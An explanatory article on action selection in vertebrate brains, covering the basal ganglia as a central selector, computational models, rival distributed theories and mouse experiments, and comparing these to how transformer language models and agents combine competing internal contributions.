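# Centralized action selection in brains and what it suggests about internal conflict in AI agents

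## The selection problem, and the parts of brains and networks it involves

Action selection is how an animal, a robot or a software agent chooses one thing to do when it could do several. Ethologists, who study animal behaviour, have long worked on the problem under the names of behaviour switching and decision-making. Roboticists encountered it when they built machines with several tasks that needed the same set of wheels. In neuroscience, an influential theory holds that the basal ganglia, a group of nuclei (clusters of nerve cells) deep in the vertebrate brain, act as a central selector. A central selector is a specialized component that is connected to all the systems competing for control of the body and determines which one gets it.

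Similarly, an artificial neural network that has learned many things may contain processes that push its output in incompatible directions at the same time. Which output results, and whether "conflict" is a good word for what happens, depends on how networks compute, which differs a good deal from how brains do.

### An animal with three behaviours

*The Basal Ganglia* (Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney, 1999) is the best-known statement of the theory. It begins with an imaginary animal that can feed, drink or escape, but can do only one of these at a time because it has one body. The paper defines a selection problem as a situation in which two or more systems need the same limited resource at once. Here the resource is the muscles and the last stretch of nerve pathway leading to them, which every movement has to use. The paper also applies the idea to resources inside the head, such as memory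 and attention.

What an animal should do depends on how urgent each behaviour is, which Redgrave and colleagues call its salience. The salience of feeding rises with external cues, such as food in view, and internal ones, such as low energy reserves. It falls as the animal fills up or if its search for food keeps failing. Saliences also need to be weighted, so that a faint sign of a predator overrides a strong appetite and grooming, which is never urgent, still happens sometimes. Evolution sets some of these weights and experience adjusts them.

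Selection works only if saliences are comparable. Hunger and fear have quite different causes, so a selector can rank them only on a single scale, a common currency. Redgrave and colleagues raised the possibility that a brain might do this as in a model by Koechlin and Burnod, where the pattern of active cells carries the content of a signal and the total intensity of firing carries its salience. Some recordings from monkey motor cortex fit the model, since the overall size of the signal affected when the animal moved but not where.

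The simplest rule for using the scale is that the strongest competitor gets everything. In a winner-take-all competition a small lead grows until one competitor is fully active and the others are silent. Mutual inhibition is enough to produce this, as a toy circuit shows. Let x₁ and x₂ be the activities of two competitors, and s₁ and s₂ their saliences. Salience raises a competitor's activity, and the rival's activity lowers it by a factor w:

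dx₁/dt = −x₁ + s₁ − w·x₂

dx₂/dt = −x₂ + s₂ − w·x₁

Activity cannot fall below zero. Subtracting the second line from the first gives the behaviour of the gap between them, d = x₁ − x₂:

dd/dt = (w − 1)·d + (s₁ − s₂)

If w is less than 1, the gap settles at a steady value, and two competitors of similar salience both stay partly active. If w is greater than 1, the gap keeps growing until the loser's activity reaches zero.

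Suppose feeding has a salience of 0.60, drinking 0.55, and w is 1.2. If neither is active at the start, feeding rises to 0.60 and drinking ends at zero. This result has two of the properties that Redgrave and colleagues want from a good switch. The change is quick and decisive even though feeding's lead was slight ("clean switching"). Drinking still has a salience of 0.55 but adds nothing to the movements of eating, so there is no "distortion".

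The remaining property is persistence. As the animal eats, its hunger soon falls to 0.54, just below its thirst. An animal that always acted on the larger number would now walk to the water, take a sip, find its thirst below its hunger and walk back. Rapid switching between closely matched options is called dithering. Boosting whichever option is currently winning prevents it. Some authors call this hysteresis, and Redgrave and colleagues suggest a positive feedback loop to supply the boost. The toy circuit already has such a loop. While the animal feeds, drinking stays suppressed until the salience of feeding drops below 0.55/1.2, or about 0.46. After the switch, feeding would have to rise above 0.66 to take over again. But the stronger the boost, the longer the animal keeps eating when a shadow passes over, unless threats are weighted heavily enough to interrupt.

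Animals face many such contests at once. People can walk and chew gum at the same time because legs and jaws are separate resources. Walking forwards while looking backwards is also physically possible, but it is usually a bad idea. Redgrave and colleagues therefore describe selection at several levels. The highest level sets the general objective, such as getting food. The next level selects actions that serve the objective, and the one below that selects the patterns of muscle activity that carry out those actions. The choice at each level limits the options at the level below.

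In the toy circuit, selection arises from the competitors acting on one another, without a separate component that chooses between them. This is usually called distributed selection. Redgrave and colleagues preferred a central selector for competition between systems scattered widely across the brain, partly because it needs far fewer connections. They also expected selection to happen throughout the brain, much of it distributed, and thought mutual inhibition probably contributed to selection inside the basal ganglia too.

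### The basal ganglia in one pass

Most input to the basal ganglia arrives at the striatum. Excitatory fibres reach it from nearly the whole cerebral cortex, from the thalamus (a relay station in the middle of the brain) and from regions involved in emotion and memory. Many of these fibres are side branches of longer ones that continue towards motor areas, so the striatum may receive something like a copy of a command already on its way to the muscles.

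The basal ganglia have far fewer output neurons than input neurons. In *The Computational Bottleneck of Basal Ganglia Output*, Humphries (2025) puts the rat striatum at about 2.8 million neurons in each hemisphere and the output nuclei together at about 30,000. The best studied of these output neurons are in the substantia nigra pars reticulata. They fire constantly, at around 30 spikes a second in rodents and 60 in primates, and release GABA, a transmitter that inhibits the cells receiving it. The basal ganglia therefore inhibit their targets at rest. A target becomes free to act when this inhibition pauses, which neuroscientists call disinhibition.

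The textbook example is a saccade, a quick jump of the eyes. LibreTexts' *Basal Ganglia, Action Selection and Reinforcement Learning* describes how the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure, launches a saccade in a particular direction when the cells for that direction fire in a burst. Other areas, including the frontal cortex, excite the cells for the planned direction, but inhibition from the substantia nigra keeps them from bursting. Certain striatal cells, normally silent, fire when conditions favour the movement, for example when it is likely to bring a reward. They inhibit the nigral cells, which pause and allow the already excited collicular cells to burst. In this account, the striatum only permits the movement, and other areas determine its details.

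The direct pathway runs straight from the striatum to the output nuclei. The indirect pathway passes through the external part of the globus pallidus first and has the opposite effect. *The direct and indirect pathways of the basal ganglia* explains the difference by counting inhibitory links. Activity at the start of the direct pathway releases the target because there are two inhibitory links in a row, while the same activity in the indirect pathway holds the target back more firmly because there are three.

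The subthalamic nucleus and dopamine also adjust the balance. The subthalamic nucleus gets input directly from the cortex and excites the output nuclei over a wide area, which briefly makes every movement harder to start. According to LibreTexts, this gives the brain more time to choose when several plans compete. Dopamine, which comes mainly from a neighbouring part of the substantia nigra, excites direct-pathway cells through D1 receptors and inhibits indirect-pathway cells through D2 receptors. A burst of dopamine typically follows a reward that was better than expected. It makes movement easier to start and changes connections in the striatum so that the same action becomes more likely next time. A dip in dopamine has the opposite effects.

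If the circuit works as a selector, the output cells that hold back the winning action should fall silent while those that hold back the losing actions keep firing or fire faster. Yoshida and Hikosaka (2025), in *Contribution of glutamatergic projections to neurons in the nonhuman primate substantia nigra*, found that firing in monkeys fell to allow a movement and rose to suppress one. Horváth and Mirnics (2026), in *Two Coordinates for Dopamine in the Basal Ganglia*, point out that both pathways are active around the start of an action, so it is too simple to think of them as a "go" switch and a "stop" switch that take turns.

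Coizet and Ambroggi (2024), in *Subcortical Contribution to the Role of the Basal Ganglia in Action Selection*, regard it as widely accepted that the basal ganglia play some role in basic selection. The circuit's other functions are less settled. Humphries lists proposals that range from choosing actions to estimating time, and the experiments in *Basal ganglia output dynamically controls skilled forelimb kinematics in real time* indicate that the output also shapes a reaching movement from moment to moment. That would be action specification, which sets how a movement is performed (its speed, force or direction) rather than which movement occurs.

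### A transformer in the same plain terms

An artificial neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed in ordinary use. The numbers the calculation produces between input and output are called activations, and they are computed afresh for every input. Very roughly, weights correspond to the strengths of connections between nerve cells, and activations to the firing of the cells.

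Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from it and adds the result back in, so that if h is the list and F the work of one layer, the update is simply

h_new = h_old + F(h_old)

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). The stream is the channel through which the layers affect one another, and it does no processing itself. Gaperon, the model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and a stream of 4,096 numbers at each token.

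A layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which then processes each position separately. A head working on the latest token gives each earlier token a degree of attention, gathers information in proportion, and adds it to the stream at the latest token. The heads in a layer work in parallel, and their results add up. Whatever a head or block adds stays in the stream unless a later part cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do this by adding the negative of what is already there.

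After the last layer, one more multiplication turns the stream at the final token into logits, one output score for every token in the vocabulary. Since the stream is a sum, each logit is also a sum. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) splits each logit into one contribution from each attention head, one from each feed-forward block and one from the original token. For example, one head might add 2.0 to the score of "Paris" while another subtracts 0.7. A rescaling step complicates the arithmetic slightly.

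The scores then become probabilities through a function called softmax, which gives token i, with score zᵢ, the probability

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

and the program usually draws one token at random in those proportions. With only two candidates, a lead of 1 in the logits means a split of about 73 to 27, and a lead of 5 means better than 99 to 1. So softmax does not silence the runner-up in the way that the toy circuit does. The draw settles the matter all the same, because only one token comes out. That token joins the input, and the whole calculation runs again to produce the next.

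*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic language model as a model plus a harness, ordinary code that calls the model in a loop, carries out commands in its output (run this program, open that page) and feeds back the results. Each action by such an agent is usually many tokens long, with a new draw for each token. In agents that learn to play games or steer robots, the network often scores the available moves directly. In both cases, the network's weights determine the agent's policy, the rule that maps situations to actions.

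### Three things that go by the name of internal conflict

Internal conflict, in the broadest sense, means that two or more active processes in one system push towards incompatible outputs. People use the phrase for at least three situations that require very different evidence.

The most modest kind of conflict is a clash between rival responses. *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) tracked two candidate tokens through the residual stream of a language model, one matching a fact and the other a counterfactual statement, and measured which one the stream favoured at each layer. The processes behind such a clash can be heuristics, learned rules of limited scope that push the output in one direction when their trigger is present. Examples would be "repeat what the prompt said" and "complete the familiar fact". The collicular cells for leftward and rightward saccades are rivals in the same sense.

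Saying that an agent has rival goals or values is a stronger claim, because a pull towards an outcome persists when the means change. If a hungry rat's usual path to food is blocked, it tries another. Suppose an AI agent has instructions to finish a project and to stay within a budget. To say that it has two goals in tension, one would want to see a pull towards thrift when it rents computers, hires a contractor and drafts a plan, not just reluctance to output one particular command. In Redgrave and colleagues' hierarchy, a conflict between goals is a contest between objectives at the top level.

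The strongest claim is that the system contains subagents, parts that each have a goal and make plans to reach it, possibly against one another. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an old tradition in AI of building agents out of beliefs, desires and intentions. A subagent would be a part of a mind that has its own beliefs, desires and intentions. A familiar human example is a person who puts the alarm clock across the room at night because they expect that in the morning they would otherwise turn it off and go back to sleep. It is arguable whether even this person contains two agents, since a single agent that knows its preferences will change overnight would behave the same way.

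Rival responses are not evidence of subagents. A heater and an air conditioner running in the same room push the temperature in opposite directions, and neither has a plan. This kind of opposition arises easily in a transformer because every logit is a sum of positive and negative terms. On almost any input, some parts push a token up while others push it down, including many inputs where nobody would speak of conflict. To make a case for subagents, a researcher would have to find separate goals within the network, predictions of consequences that serve each goal, and some sign that one part's activity changes with what the other is about to do. Probes, which read information out of a network's activity, can help, as can ablation and patching, which interfere with that activity. But a probe alone will not settle the question, because, as van Duijn and colleagues warn, information can be present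 in a layer without the model using it for its output.

The same caution applies to animals. The imaginary animal's feeding and escape systems compete hard for control of a single body, but the account doesn't require either system to have a plan, or any information about the other beyond the inhibition it receives.

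## Theory: why a brain might have a central selector

The case for a central selector began as a question of design. Before turning to anatomy, Redgrave and colleagues compared three ways to build a system that must choose which of several competing behaviors controls its muscles, and considered the drawbacks of each for an animal.

### Three designs and their wiring

Fixed priority is the simplest method of selection. In the subsumption architecture, which the roboticist Rodney Brooks devised for mobile robots in the 1980s, a stack of layers controls the robot. Each layer links its own sensors to the motors and produces one kind of behaviour. A higher layer can block a lower layer's output and substitute its own, but not the reverse. The robot reacts fast because it never has to compare anything. But its designer has to rank the layers in advance, which gets harder with every layer added.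 No ranking suits the imaginary animal that feeds, drinks and escapes. If feeding always outranks drinking, an animal with plenty of food and a slight appetite never drinks.

Vertebrates seem to use something like fixed priority in emergencies. *Forced Moves or Good Tricks in Design Space?* (Prescott, 2007) describes the Mauthner cells, a pair of giant neurons in the brainstem of most fish. They fire when the fish bends sharply to escape a predator. Fish that lose these cells still turn nearly as fast and as strongly as before, so the cells may mainly serve to suppress any other behaviour that could interfere with the escape.

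In the mutual inhibition design, every competitor inhibits every other, as in the toy circuit of the previous section. This design is common in nervous systems, and it is flexible, because stronger or weaker links can produce almost any pattern of dominance. One of Prescott's examples is the switch between sleep and waking. One group of cells in the hypothalamus fires during sleep, and several groups in the brainstem fire during waking. The sleep cells and the waking cells inhibit each other, so the brain switches quickly between the two states and spends little time in between.

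With a central switch, the competitors have no links to one another. Each sends its salience to the switch, which sends back a signal that either releases or suppresses that competitor.

With many competitors, a central switch needs far less wiring than mutual inhibition. Mutual inhibition among n competitors takes n(n − 1) links, because each must connect to all the others, while a switch takes 2n, because each competitor needs only one link to the switch and one back.

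| Competitors | Mutual inhibition | Central switch |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 10 | 90 | 20 |
| 100 | 9,900 | 200 |

Mutual inhibition and a central switch need the same number of links for three competitors, and mutual inhibition needs fewer for two. Adding a competitor to a group of n takes 2n new links under mutual inhibition, n outgoing and n incoming, but only 2 with a switch, however large the group is. Redgrave and colleagues, who took this comparison from earlier work on animal behaviour and robots, reasoned that nerve fibres and their activity use energy, so evolution should favour the design that uses less energy wherever both do the job. Prescott adds that, for geometric reasons, larger brains can't keep distant regions as densely connected as small brains do.

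The count assumes that every action competes with every other, although some, such as walking and chewing, need no link between them. It also treats the central switch as a single point. If the switch compares its inputs through mutual inhibition, as Redgrave and colleagues thought likely, it needs internal links too, and the saving is mostly in long-distance wiring. The count also overstates the wiring that distributed selection needs, because competitors don't have to inhibit one another pair by pair. They could all excite one shared pool of inhibitory cells that inhibits them all in return, which takes only 2n links. It is debatable whether such a pool is a central selector. It connects to every competitor and its only function is to make them compete, but it treats them all alike and doesn't pick a winner.

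### Keeping selection separate

Redgrave and colleagues also argued that a central selector makes the brain more modular. If one component selects actions and others handle vision and movement, evolution can improve any of them without disrupting the rest. In a distributed design, a change that evolved for some other reason can alter how the animal chooses.

The toy circuit shows how easily this could happen. With feeding at a salience of 0.60, drinking at 0.55 and an inhibition factor w of 1.2, feeding suppressed drinking completely. Suppose the inhibitory cells also help to time the animal's chewing, and a mutation improves this timing but also lowers w to 0.9. The circuit now settles with feeding at about 0.55 and drinking at about 0.05. The animal chews better but makes faint drinking movements as it eats.

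Modularity is an advantage only if selection is a separable job, and in some animals it isn't. Redgrave and colleagues themselves pointed to invertebrate circuits that generate several rhythmic movements and switch between them when their input or chemical signals change slightly. It is hard to sort the cells of such a circuit into those that switch and those that control movement.

Their claim about vertebrates was correspondingly limited, and gave the basal ganglia no "monopoly on selection". Several of the same researchers also allowed, in Prescott, Montes Gonzalez and colleagues (2024), *Simulated Dopamine Modulation of a Neurorobotic Model of the Basal Ganglia*, that the brain may also make some choices without comparing saliences. Refuting the theory would therefore require showing that the basal ganglia don't settle the contests between distant systems; evidence of distributed selection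 somewhere in the brain wouldn't be enough.

### Focused inhibition against diffuse excitation

The 1999 paper left open how the basal ganglia would select the winning action. Gurney, Prescott and Redgrave proposed a mechanism in *A computational model of action selection in the basal ganglia* (2001). Their model, now usually called the GPR model after their initials, divides each nucleus into channels, parallel groups of neurons that each represent one action. A channel's input activity represents the salience of its action.

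The output nuclei receive two opposing signals. Striatal cells with D1 receptors inhibit only the output cells of their own channel, while cells in the subthalamic nucleus excite the output cells of all channels. Each output cell therefore receives excitation that reflects the total demand for action and inhibition that reflects the salience of its own action. If the inhibition is strong enough, the cell stops firing and its target can become active.

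A much simplified version, which is not the model's own equation, shows the principle:

output = 0.05 + 0.5 × (sum of all saliences) − own salience

Results below zero count as zero, because cells can't fire at a negative rate. With saliences of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, the sum is 1.5 and the shared part of the formula comes to 0.8, so the outputs are 0, 0.3 and 0.6. Only the first channel is released. The other two are under stronger inhibition than at rest, when every output would be 0.05. Here the channels affect one another only through the shared sum.

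The simplified version has a serious fault, because an animal that used it would freeze whenever it had many things to do. If a fourth action joins with a salience of 0.2, the sum rises to 1.7, the shared part to 0.9 and the first channel's output to 0.1. No action is then released, although the leader is as far ahead of its nearest rival as before.

The full model avoids the fault with a feedback loop. The subthalamic nucleus excites the external globus pallidus, which inhibits the subthalamic nucleus, so extra input partly cancels itself. In the simplified formula, this would be like lowering the 0.5 to 0.44 when the fourth action arrives, which brings the first channel's output back to about zero. Humphries and Gurney (2021), in *Making decisions in the dark basement of the brain*, call this capacity scaling and count it among the model's main contributions. In the GPR model, the route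 through the external globus pallidus belongs to a "control" pathway that keeps the "selection" pathway working properly as the number and strength of the competitors change. Before this model, neuroscientists had usually thought of that route as a brake on movement.

An early version of the model shows both parts at work. In *The Basal Ganglia viewed as an Action Selection Device*, Gurney, Prescott and Redgrave (1998) switched on three competitors one after another. The first, with a salience of 0.6, won at once. The second, at 0.5, stayed suppressed. The third, at 0.8, took over, and the model shut the other two out. A late arrival can take over because it raises the excitation of every channel, which cancels the current selection, while its own striatal cells silence its own output. When the researchers cut the link from the external globus pallidus to the subthalamic nucleus and repeated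 the sequence, the model didn't properly release its winners, and the inhibition on the first competitor rose as soon as the weaker one appeared.

A later version added the loop from the basal ganglia through the thalamus to the cortex and back. According to Prescott and colleagues, this made selection cleaner and made selected actions persist, because releasing an action also strengthens the input that supports it. Dopamine adjusts how strict the selection is. Raising dopamine in the model lowers the basal ganglia's inhibitory output, so more than one channel may open, fully or partly.

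These results show that a circuit wired roughly like the basal ganglia can select actions. They are weaker evidence that the real circuit does, because Gurney, Prescott and Redgrave assumed selection and looked for an interpretation of the anatomy that fit. The model also selects well without most of the striatum's internal wiring, and Humphries and Gurney admit that this left them wondering what the wiring is for. They also note that the model treats the globus pallidus as uniform, although researchers have since found at least two kinds of cell there with different inputs and targets. They think the model was flawed from the start and should be judged by whether it has been useful.

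### Choosing well from noisy evidence

The GPR model takes saliences as given inputs. In real life, they often rest on unreliable evidence, and an animal also has to judge when it has enough evidence. In *Properties of Neurons in External Globus Pallidus Can Support Optimal Action Selection*, Bogacz, Martin Moraud and colleagues (2016) give the example of a trained rat that hears a series of beeps and must press the left or the right lever. Each beep is either low or high, with a 70% chance of being low when left is correct and a 30% chance when right is correct.

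If the levers are equally likely to be correct at the start, each low beep multiplies the odds in favour of left by 7/3, and each high beep divides them by the same amount. To be at least 99% sure, the rat should press left once it has heard six more low beeps than high ones, when the odds are about 161 to 1. Statisticians call this rule, which depends only on the difference between the two totals, the sequential probability ratio test. For two options, no other procedure with the same error rate needs fewer beeps on average. A rat that waited for either total to reach a fixed number, a rule known as a race, would take longer for the same accuracy.

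Bogacz and Gurney (2007), in *The Basal Ganglia and Cortex Implement Optimal Decision Making Between Alternative Actions*, argued that the basal ganglia have the right wiring for an extension of this test to many options. Let yᵢ be the evidence so far for action i, suitably scaled. Bogacz and Gurney treat this as the action's salience. If exactly one action is correct and all were equally likely at the start, the probability that it is action i is

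Pᵢ = exp(yᵢ) / Σₖ exp(yₖ)

This is the softmax function from the previous section. The test is to act as soon as one of these probabilities passes a threshold. Taking the logarithm and reversing its sign gives

outputᵢ = ln Σₖ exp(yₖ) − yᵢ

A shared term that grows with every salience raises each channel's output, and the channel's own salience lowers it, as in the simplified GPR formula. A low output means a high probability, so acting when a probability is high enough is the same as acting when an output falls low enough, which is how disinhibition works.

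Suppose three actions have saliences of 3, 1 and 1. The first has an output of 0.24 and a probability of 79%. If the second action's salience rises to 2.5, the first's output rises to 0.55 and its probability drops to 57%, even though the evidence for it hasn't changed. A race would give the same result in both cases because it depends only on the leader's total. The shared term makes the animal wait longer when another action is a strong competitor.

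In Bogacz and Gurney's account, the direct pathway performs the subtraction, and the subthalamic nucleus and globus pallidus together compute the shared term. The computation is exact only if the firing rate of subthalamic cells rises exponentially with their input. This is unusual for neurons, and earlier models had assumed a different relationship. Bogacz and Gurney fitted exponential curves to published recordings of subthalamic cells and found a good match at rates below 135 spikes a second. This is the most impressive part of the work because they had derived the requirement from the mathematics and the wiring, without using those recordings, although the cells could have this property for other reasons.

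The gain in speed was more modest. They simulated choices among ten options with an error rate of 1%. A race model took 676 milliseconds on average and a mutual inhibition model took 628. A version of their basal ganglia model with a simpler, linear globus pallidus took 607, or 545 after they tuned its parameters. With only two options, their main model and mutual inhibition performed almost equally well.

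With more than two options, the proof of optimality covers only the limit in which the error rate approaches zero. The theory applies to well-practised tasks and assumes that successive pieces of evidence are independent. It also gives each action its own channel. Bogacz and Gurney asked whether moving a hand 10 centimetres to the left is a different action from moving it 15. If it is, the basal ganglia would need an infinite number of channels. They suggested that separate channels might represent movements of different joints, with the details of each movement spread across the cells within a channel.

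One of their results makes the theory harder to test. If the cortex runs its own competition through mutual inhibition before anything reaches the basal ganglia, that competition subtracts the same amount from every salience, at least in the version they analysed. The shared term drops by the same amount, so the outputs and decision times don't change. Reaction times alone therefore can't show whether the cortex also ran a competition. *A probabilistic, distributed, recursive mechanism for decision-making in the brain* (Caballero, Humphries and Gurney, 2018) describes a later model that spreads the calculation around the whole loop of cortex, basal ganglia and thalamus, so the basal ganglia don't make the decision alone in that model.

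### What evolution suggests

Lampreys are jawless fish whose ancestors split from those of other living vertebrates about 560 million years ago, according to Grillner, Robertson and Stephenson-Jones (2013), in *The evolutionary origin of the vertebrate basal ganglia*. Their review describes lamprey basal ganglia that match those of mammals in detail. Both have a striatum with separate D1 and D2 cells, a subthalamic nucleus, and output cells that fire constantly and release GABA. In both lampreys and rodents, the striatum's responses grow during a train of signals from the cortex, or its lamprey counterpart, and shrink during a train from the thalamus.

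Grillner and colleagues think that the circuit has one module for each type of movement, such as walking, chewing or moving the eyes. As vertebrates acquired new behaviours, evolution would have added copies of the module without redesigning it. This fits the point that a central switch is easy to extend. An animal can't turn left and right at once, so something has to give one movement priority, but the researchers wrote that the mechanisms "remain to be understood". They thought that circuits further downstream might choose between left and right. The circuit's conservation over such a long time implies that it does something important, but that could be controlling the vigour of movements or learning from reward rather than selecting actions.

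Prescott asked whether central selection was a "forced move", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for a design that a task makes almost unavoidable. Jellyfish manage without it. In *Aglantha digitale*, slow swimming and fast escape use some of the same giant nerve fibres, and Prescott found no part of the nervous system that specializes in choosing between them. Flatworms, by contrast, have a left and a right side and a simple brain, and in *Notoplana* the brain normally keeps a local feeding reflex in check and enables a coordinated response. When food touches the rear edge of a healthy worm, it grips the food, turns its front end round and passes the food to its mouth. After researchers removed the brain, the worm dragged the food along its underside without turning, and kept doing so even when its gut was full.

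The biologists Harold Koopowitz and Larry Keenan concluded that brains first evolved to stop the two sides of the body from doing contradictory things. Prescott reads this as a claim that the first brains were central selectors. This reading may go too far, since coordinating two sides also takes timing and communication. But in the worms, a central structure does hold back local reflexes.

Prescott argues that a central selector saves wiring as vertebrate brains get larger. This explains the lamprey less well, because it has the whole basal ganglia circuit despite its small brain and few behaviours, and a central switch saves little or no wiring when few behaviours compete. Saving wiring may therefore better explain why larger vertebrates kept the basal ganglia than how the basal ganglia arose. Prescott also proposes a second central selector, the medial reticular formation in the brainstem.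 Infant rats can switch between simple behaviours before their basal ganglia have developed, and so can animals that have lost most of the brain above the brainstem. If he is right, vertebrates have more than one central selector, and something must coordinate them.

Prescott's survey leaves out insects, which provide another possible test. In 2013 Nicholas Strausfeld and Frank Hirth argued that the central complex, a group of structures in the middle of the insect brain, corresponds to the vertebrate basal ganglia. They cited similarities in the genes that build the two, in their circuits and in their use of dopamine, and concluded that both descend from a structure in a common ancestor. Other researchers doubt the shared descent, and the central complex is best known for tracking the insect's heading and for steering. Shared descent would help the design argument less than separate origins,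 because two lineages that each evolved a central selector would be stronger evidence that brains need one than two that inherited the same one.

### Competition without a central selector

The main rival theory is Paul Cisek's affordance competition hypothesis. An affordance is an opportunity for action that the surroundings offer, such as a branch within reach or a gap to run through. On this hypothesis, the brain begins to prepare several available actions at the same time, and they compete in the regions that prepare them. In the traditional view, the brain first builds a description of the world, then decides what to do, and then works out the movement. Cisek and Kalaska (2010), in *Neural Mechanisms for Interacting with a World Full of Action Choices*, argued against dividing behaviour into these stages.

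Part of the motivation came from recordings that didn't fit the stages. *Limb apraxia and the "affordance competition hypothesis"* gives the example of the lateral intraparietal area, a region of monkey cortex. Researchers have described it as controlling gaze, representing space relative to the body, and representing how much an option is worth. In a brain that worked in stages, these would be separate jobs. If the region is preparing possible eye movements and weighing them at the same time, its cells should carry all this information together.

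*Computational mechanism underlying switching of motor actions* (Zhong, Pouratian and Christopoulos, 2025) shows how the competition could work by simulating a sheet of neurons, each of which responds most strongly to one direction of reach. Cells excite their neighbors and inhibit more distant cells. Seeing two targets produces two peaks of activity. Expected reward raises a peak and expected effort lowers it. The peaks compete until one passes a threshold, which triggers a reach in that direction. The same activity represents how desirable a reach is and specifies its direction, so the model needs no separate component to read the saliences and signal the result.

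This arrangement has advantages over a central switch. How hard an action is often depends on its details. Whether to reach for a cup or a glass may depend on what is in the way, and a selector that received only a salience for each would need another part of the brain to work that out first. Preparing actions in parallel also saves time if the world changes, because the alternative is already partly ready. A map also handles the problem of the 10-centimetre and 15-centimetre movements, because it doesn't need to divide the possible movements into a list of channels. Similar movements occupy neighbouring cells and support each other, while very different ones compete.

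The wiring argument is also weaker because reaches in different directions compete within one region, where inhibitory connections can be short. The 9,900 long-distance links in the table are needed only if a hundred competitors are each in a separate place and inhibit one another directly.

Some choices involve distant regions, and for these Cisek proposed a distributed consensus. *Getting into predictive processing's great guessing game* explains that no particular process settles the decision. Different regions favour actions on different grounds, with prefrontal areas contributing rules and the basal ganglia contributing predictions of reward. The first region to commit to an action influences the others, and their agreement is the decision. The decisive region can vary. It might be one that handles sensation after a sudden noise, or one that handles rules in a game of chess. The basal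 ganglia are important in this account, but they are one of several sources of bias.

The hypothesis also complicates the argument from modularity. Separating action selection from movement control makes each easier to improve, but it discards details that a good choice may depend on. An animal needs those details more when choosing between two branches than when choosing between sleep and flight. The hypothesis is most convincing for choices like the first, where the alternatives are represented in the same map. Eating and fleeing involve different regions and muscles, and it is less clear how several regions would settle quickly on one action when their activity favors different ones. Links between the regions could make this possible, but they would again require long-distance wiring.

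The two theories can also be combined. *A Computational Model of Dual Competition* simulates one competition in the basal ganglia and another in the cortex. The basal ganglia could still choose when the connections that support competition in the cortex were switched off. The cortex could also choose without the output of the basal ganglia, though generally more slowly. Once learning had brought the two into agreement, the model decided faster than with either alone. It decided more slowly when they favoured different moves.

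The theories make different predictions about what happens when the output nuclei stop firing. If the basal ganglia are a central selector, their constant inhibition blocks the actions that were not selected, so removing it should let incompatible actions occur together. If the cortex can select an action by itself, the animal should still choose one action at a time, perhaps more slowly or with less regard for reward. The theories also differ on timing. If there is a central selector, its activity should show which action has been chosen before the cortex's does, while in a distributed consensus either could be first. Zhong and colleagues studied people who had to switch from one reach to another and got a mixed answer to a related question, whether switching requires a separate mechanism to pause the first movement.

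## Recordings and stimulation: does the vertebrate circuit choose?

Neuroscientists test whether the real basal ganglia select actions, as the simulated ones do, by recording from cells there while an animal chooses, then changing the cells' firing to see whether the choice changes. Much of the recent work uses optogenetics, in which researchers give one type of cell a gene for a light-sensitive protein, then excite or silence those cells for a fraction of a second with light from an optical fibre. This lets them manipulate the direct and indirect pathways separately, even though their cells are mixed together in the striatum.

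If the basal ganglia select actions, interfering with their activity at the right moment should make a mouse press the wrong lever, but with a normal movement. If they specify how an action is performed, the mouse should still press the lever it was going to press, but too slowly, too weakly or slightly off target. One circuit could do both, and many experiments can't distinguish selection from specification.

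### Left after two seconds, right after eight

The most direct evidence for selection comes from Li and Jin, in *Multiple dynamic interactions from basal ganglia direct and indirect pathways mediate action*. They put mice in a box with two levers, which slid back into the wall and reappeared after either 2 or 8 seconds. Pressing the left lever earned sugar water after the short wait, and pressing the right lever earned it after the long one. Only the first press counted. Over two weeks of training, the mice went from guessing to more than 90% correct. Since they couldn't know how long each wait would be, they went to the left side first and crossed to the right at about 4 seconds if the levers hadn't reappeared. This let Li and Jin watch the switch from one choice to the other as it happened.

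Li and Jin recorded 261 cells in the substantia nigra pars reticulata, and 211 of them changed their firing during correct long trials. Firing fell steadily in 102 cells and rose steadily in 56, while the rest changed only briefly. The difference in firing between the falling and rising groups followed a curve much like the mouse's path from left to right. Li and Jin then added unrewarded trials with intermediate waits, such as 3.2 or 5 seconds. The mice pressed the right lever more often after longer waits, and the proportion of right presses correlated almost perfectly with the difference between the groups (R = 0.98).

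That correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because any two quantities that climb steadily between 2 and 8 seconds will correlate strongly, even if one of them only tracks elapsed time. Li and Jin therefore withheld the levers for 16 seconds on a few trials, a delay the mice had never experienced. The mice sometimes stayed on the right and sometimes went back to the left, and the output cells' firing before the press differed accordingly. If the firing had only tracked elapsed time, it would have kept changing in the same direction whichever side the mice chose.

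They also reversed the rule, so that a short wait now meant right and a long wait meant left, and recorded the same cells under both rules on the same day. Cells whose firing had fallen during long trials now increased their firing, and vice versa. Time and expected reward were the same under both rules, so neither can explain the change.

The choice is harder to separate from the walk to the lever. Li and Jin point out that the cells fired differently when a mouse stood on the left in a correct trial than when it stood there in an error trial, so the firing didn't simply reflect position. But the mice followed no regular path in error trials, so cells that helped control a practised sequence of movements and played no part in the choice might show the same difference.

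### Silencing and destroying the same pathway

To test for cause and effect, Li and Jin excited or silenced striatal cells with light during the last second before the levers returned. In other mice they destroyed the cells with a toxin. As almost everyone would expect, exciting the direct pathway made choices on long trials more accurate, and silencing or destroying it made them less accurate.

The indirect pathway was more puzzling. In the older "go/no-go" account, it holds back the action the animal is about to take. In the more recent "co-activation" account, it holds back competing actions while the direct pathway releases the chosen one. The two accounts make opposite predictions about accuracy, and neither account's predictions were all correct.

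| Change to the indirect pathway | Go/no-go prediction | Co-activation prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excite with light | Worse | Better | Worse |
| Silence with light | Better | Worse | Better |
| Destroy with toxin | Better | Worse | Worse |

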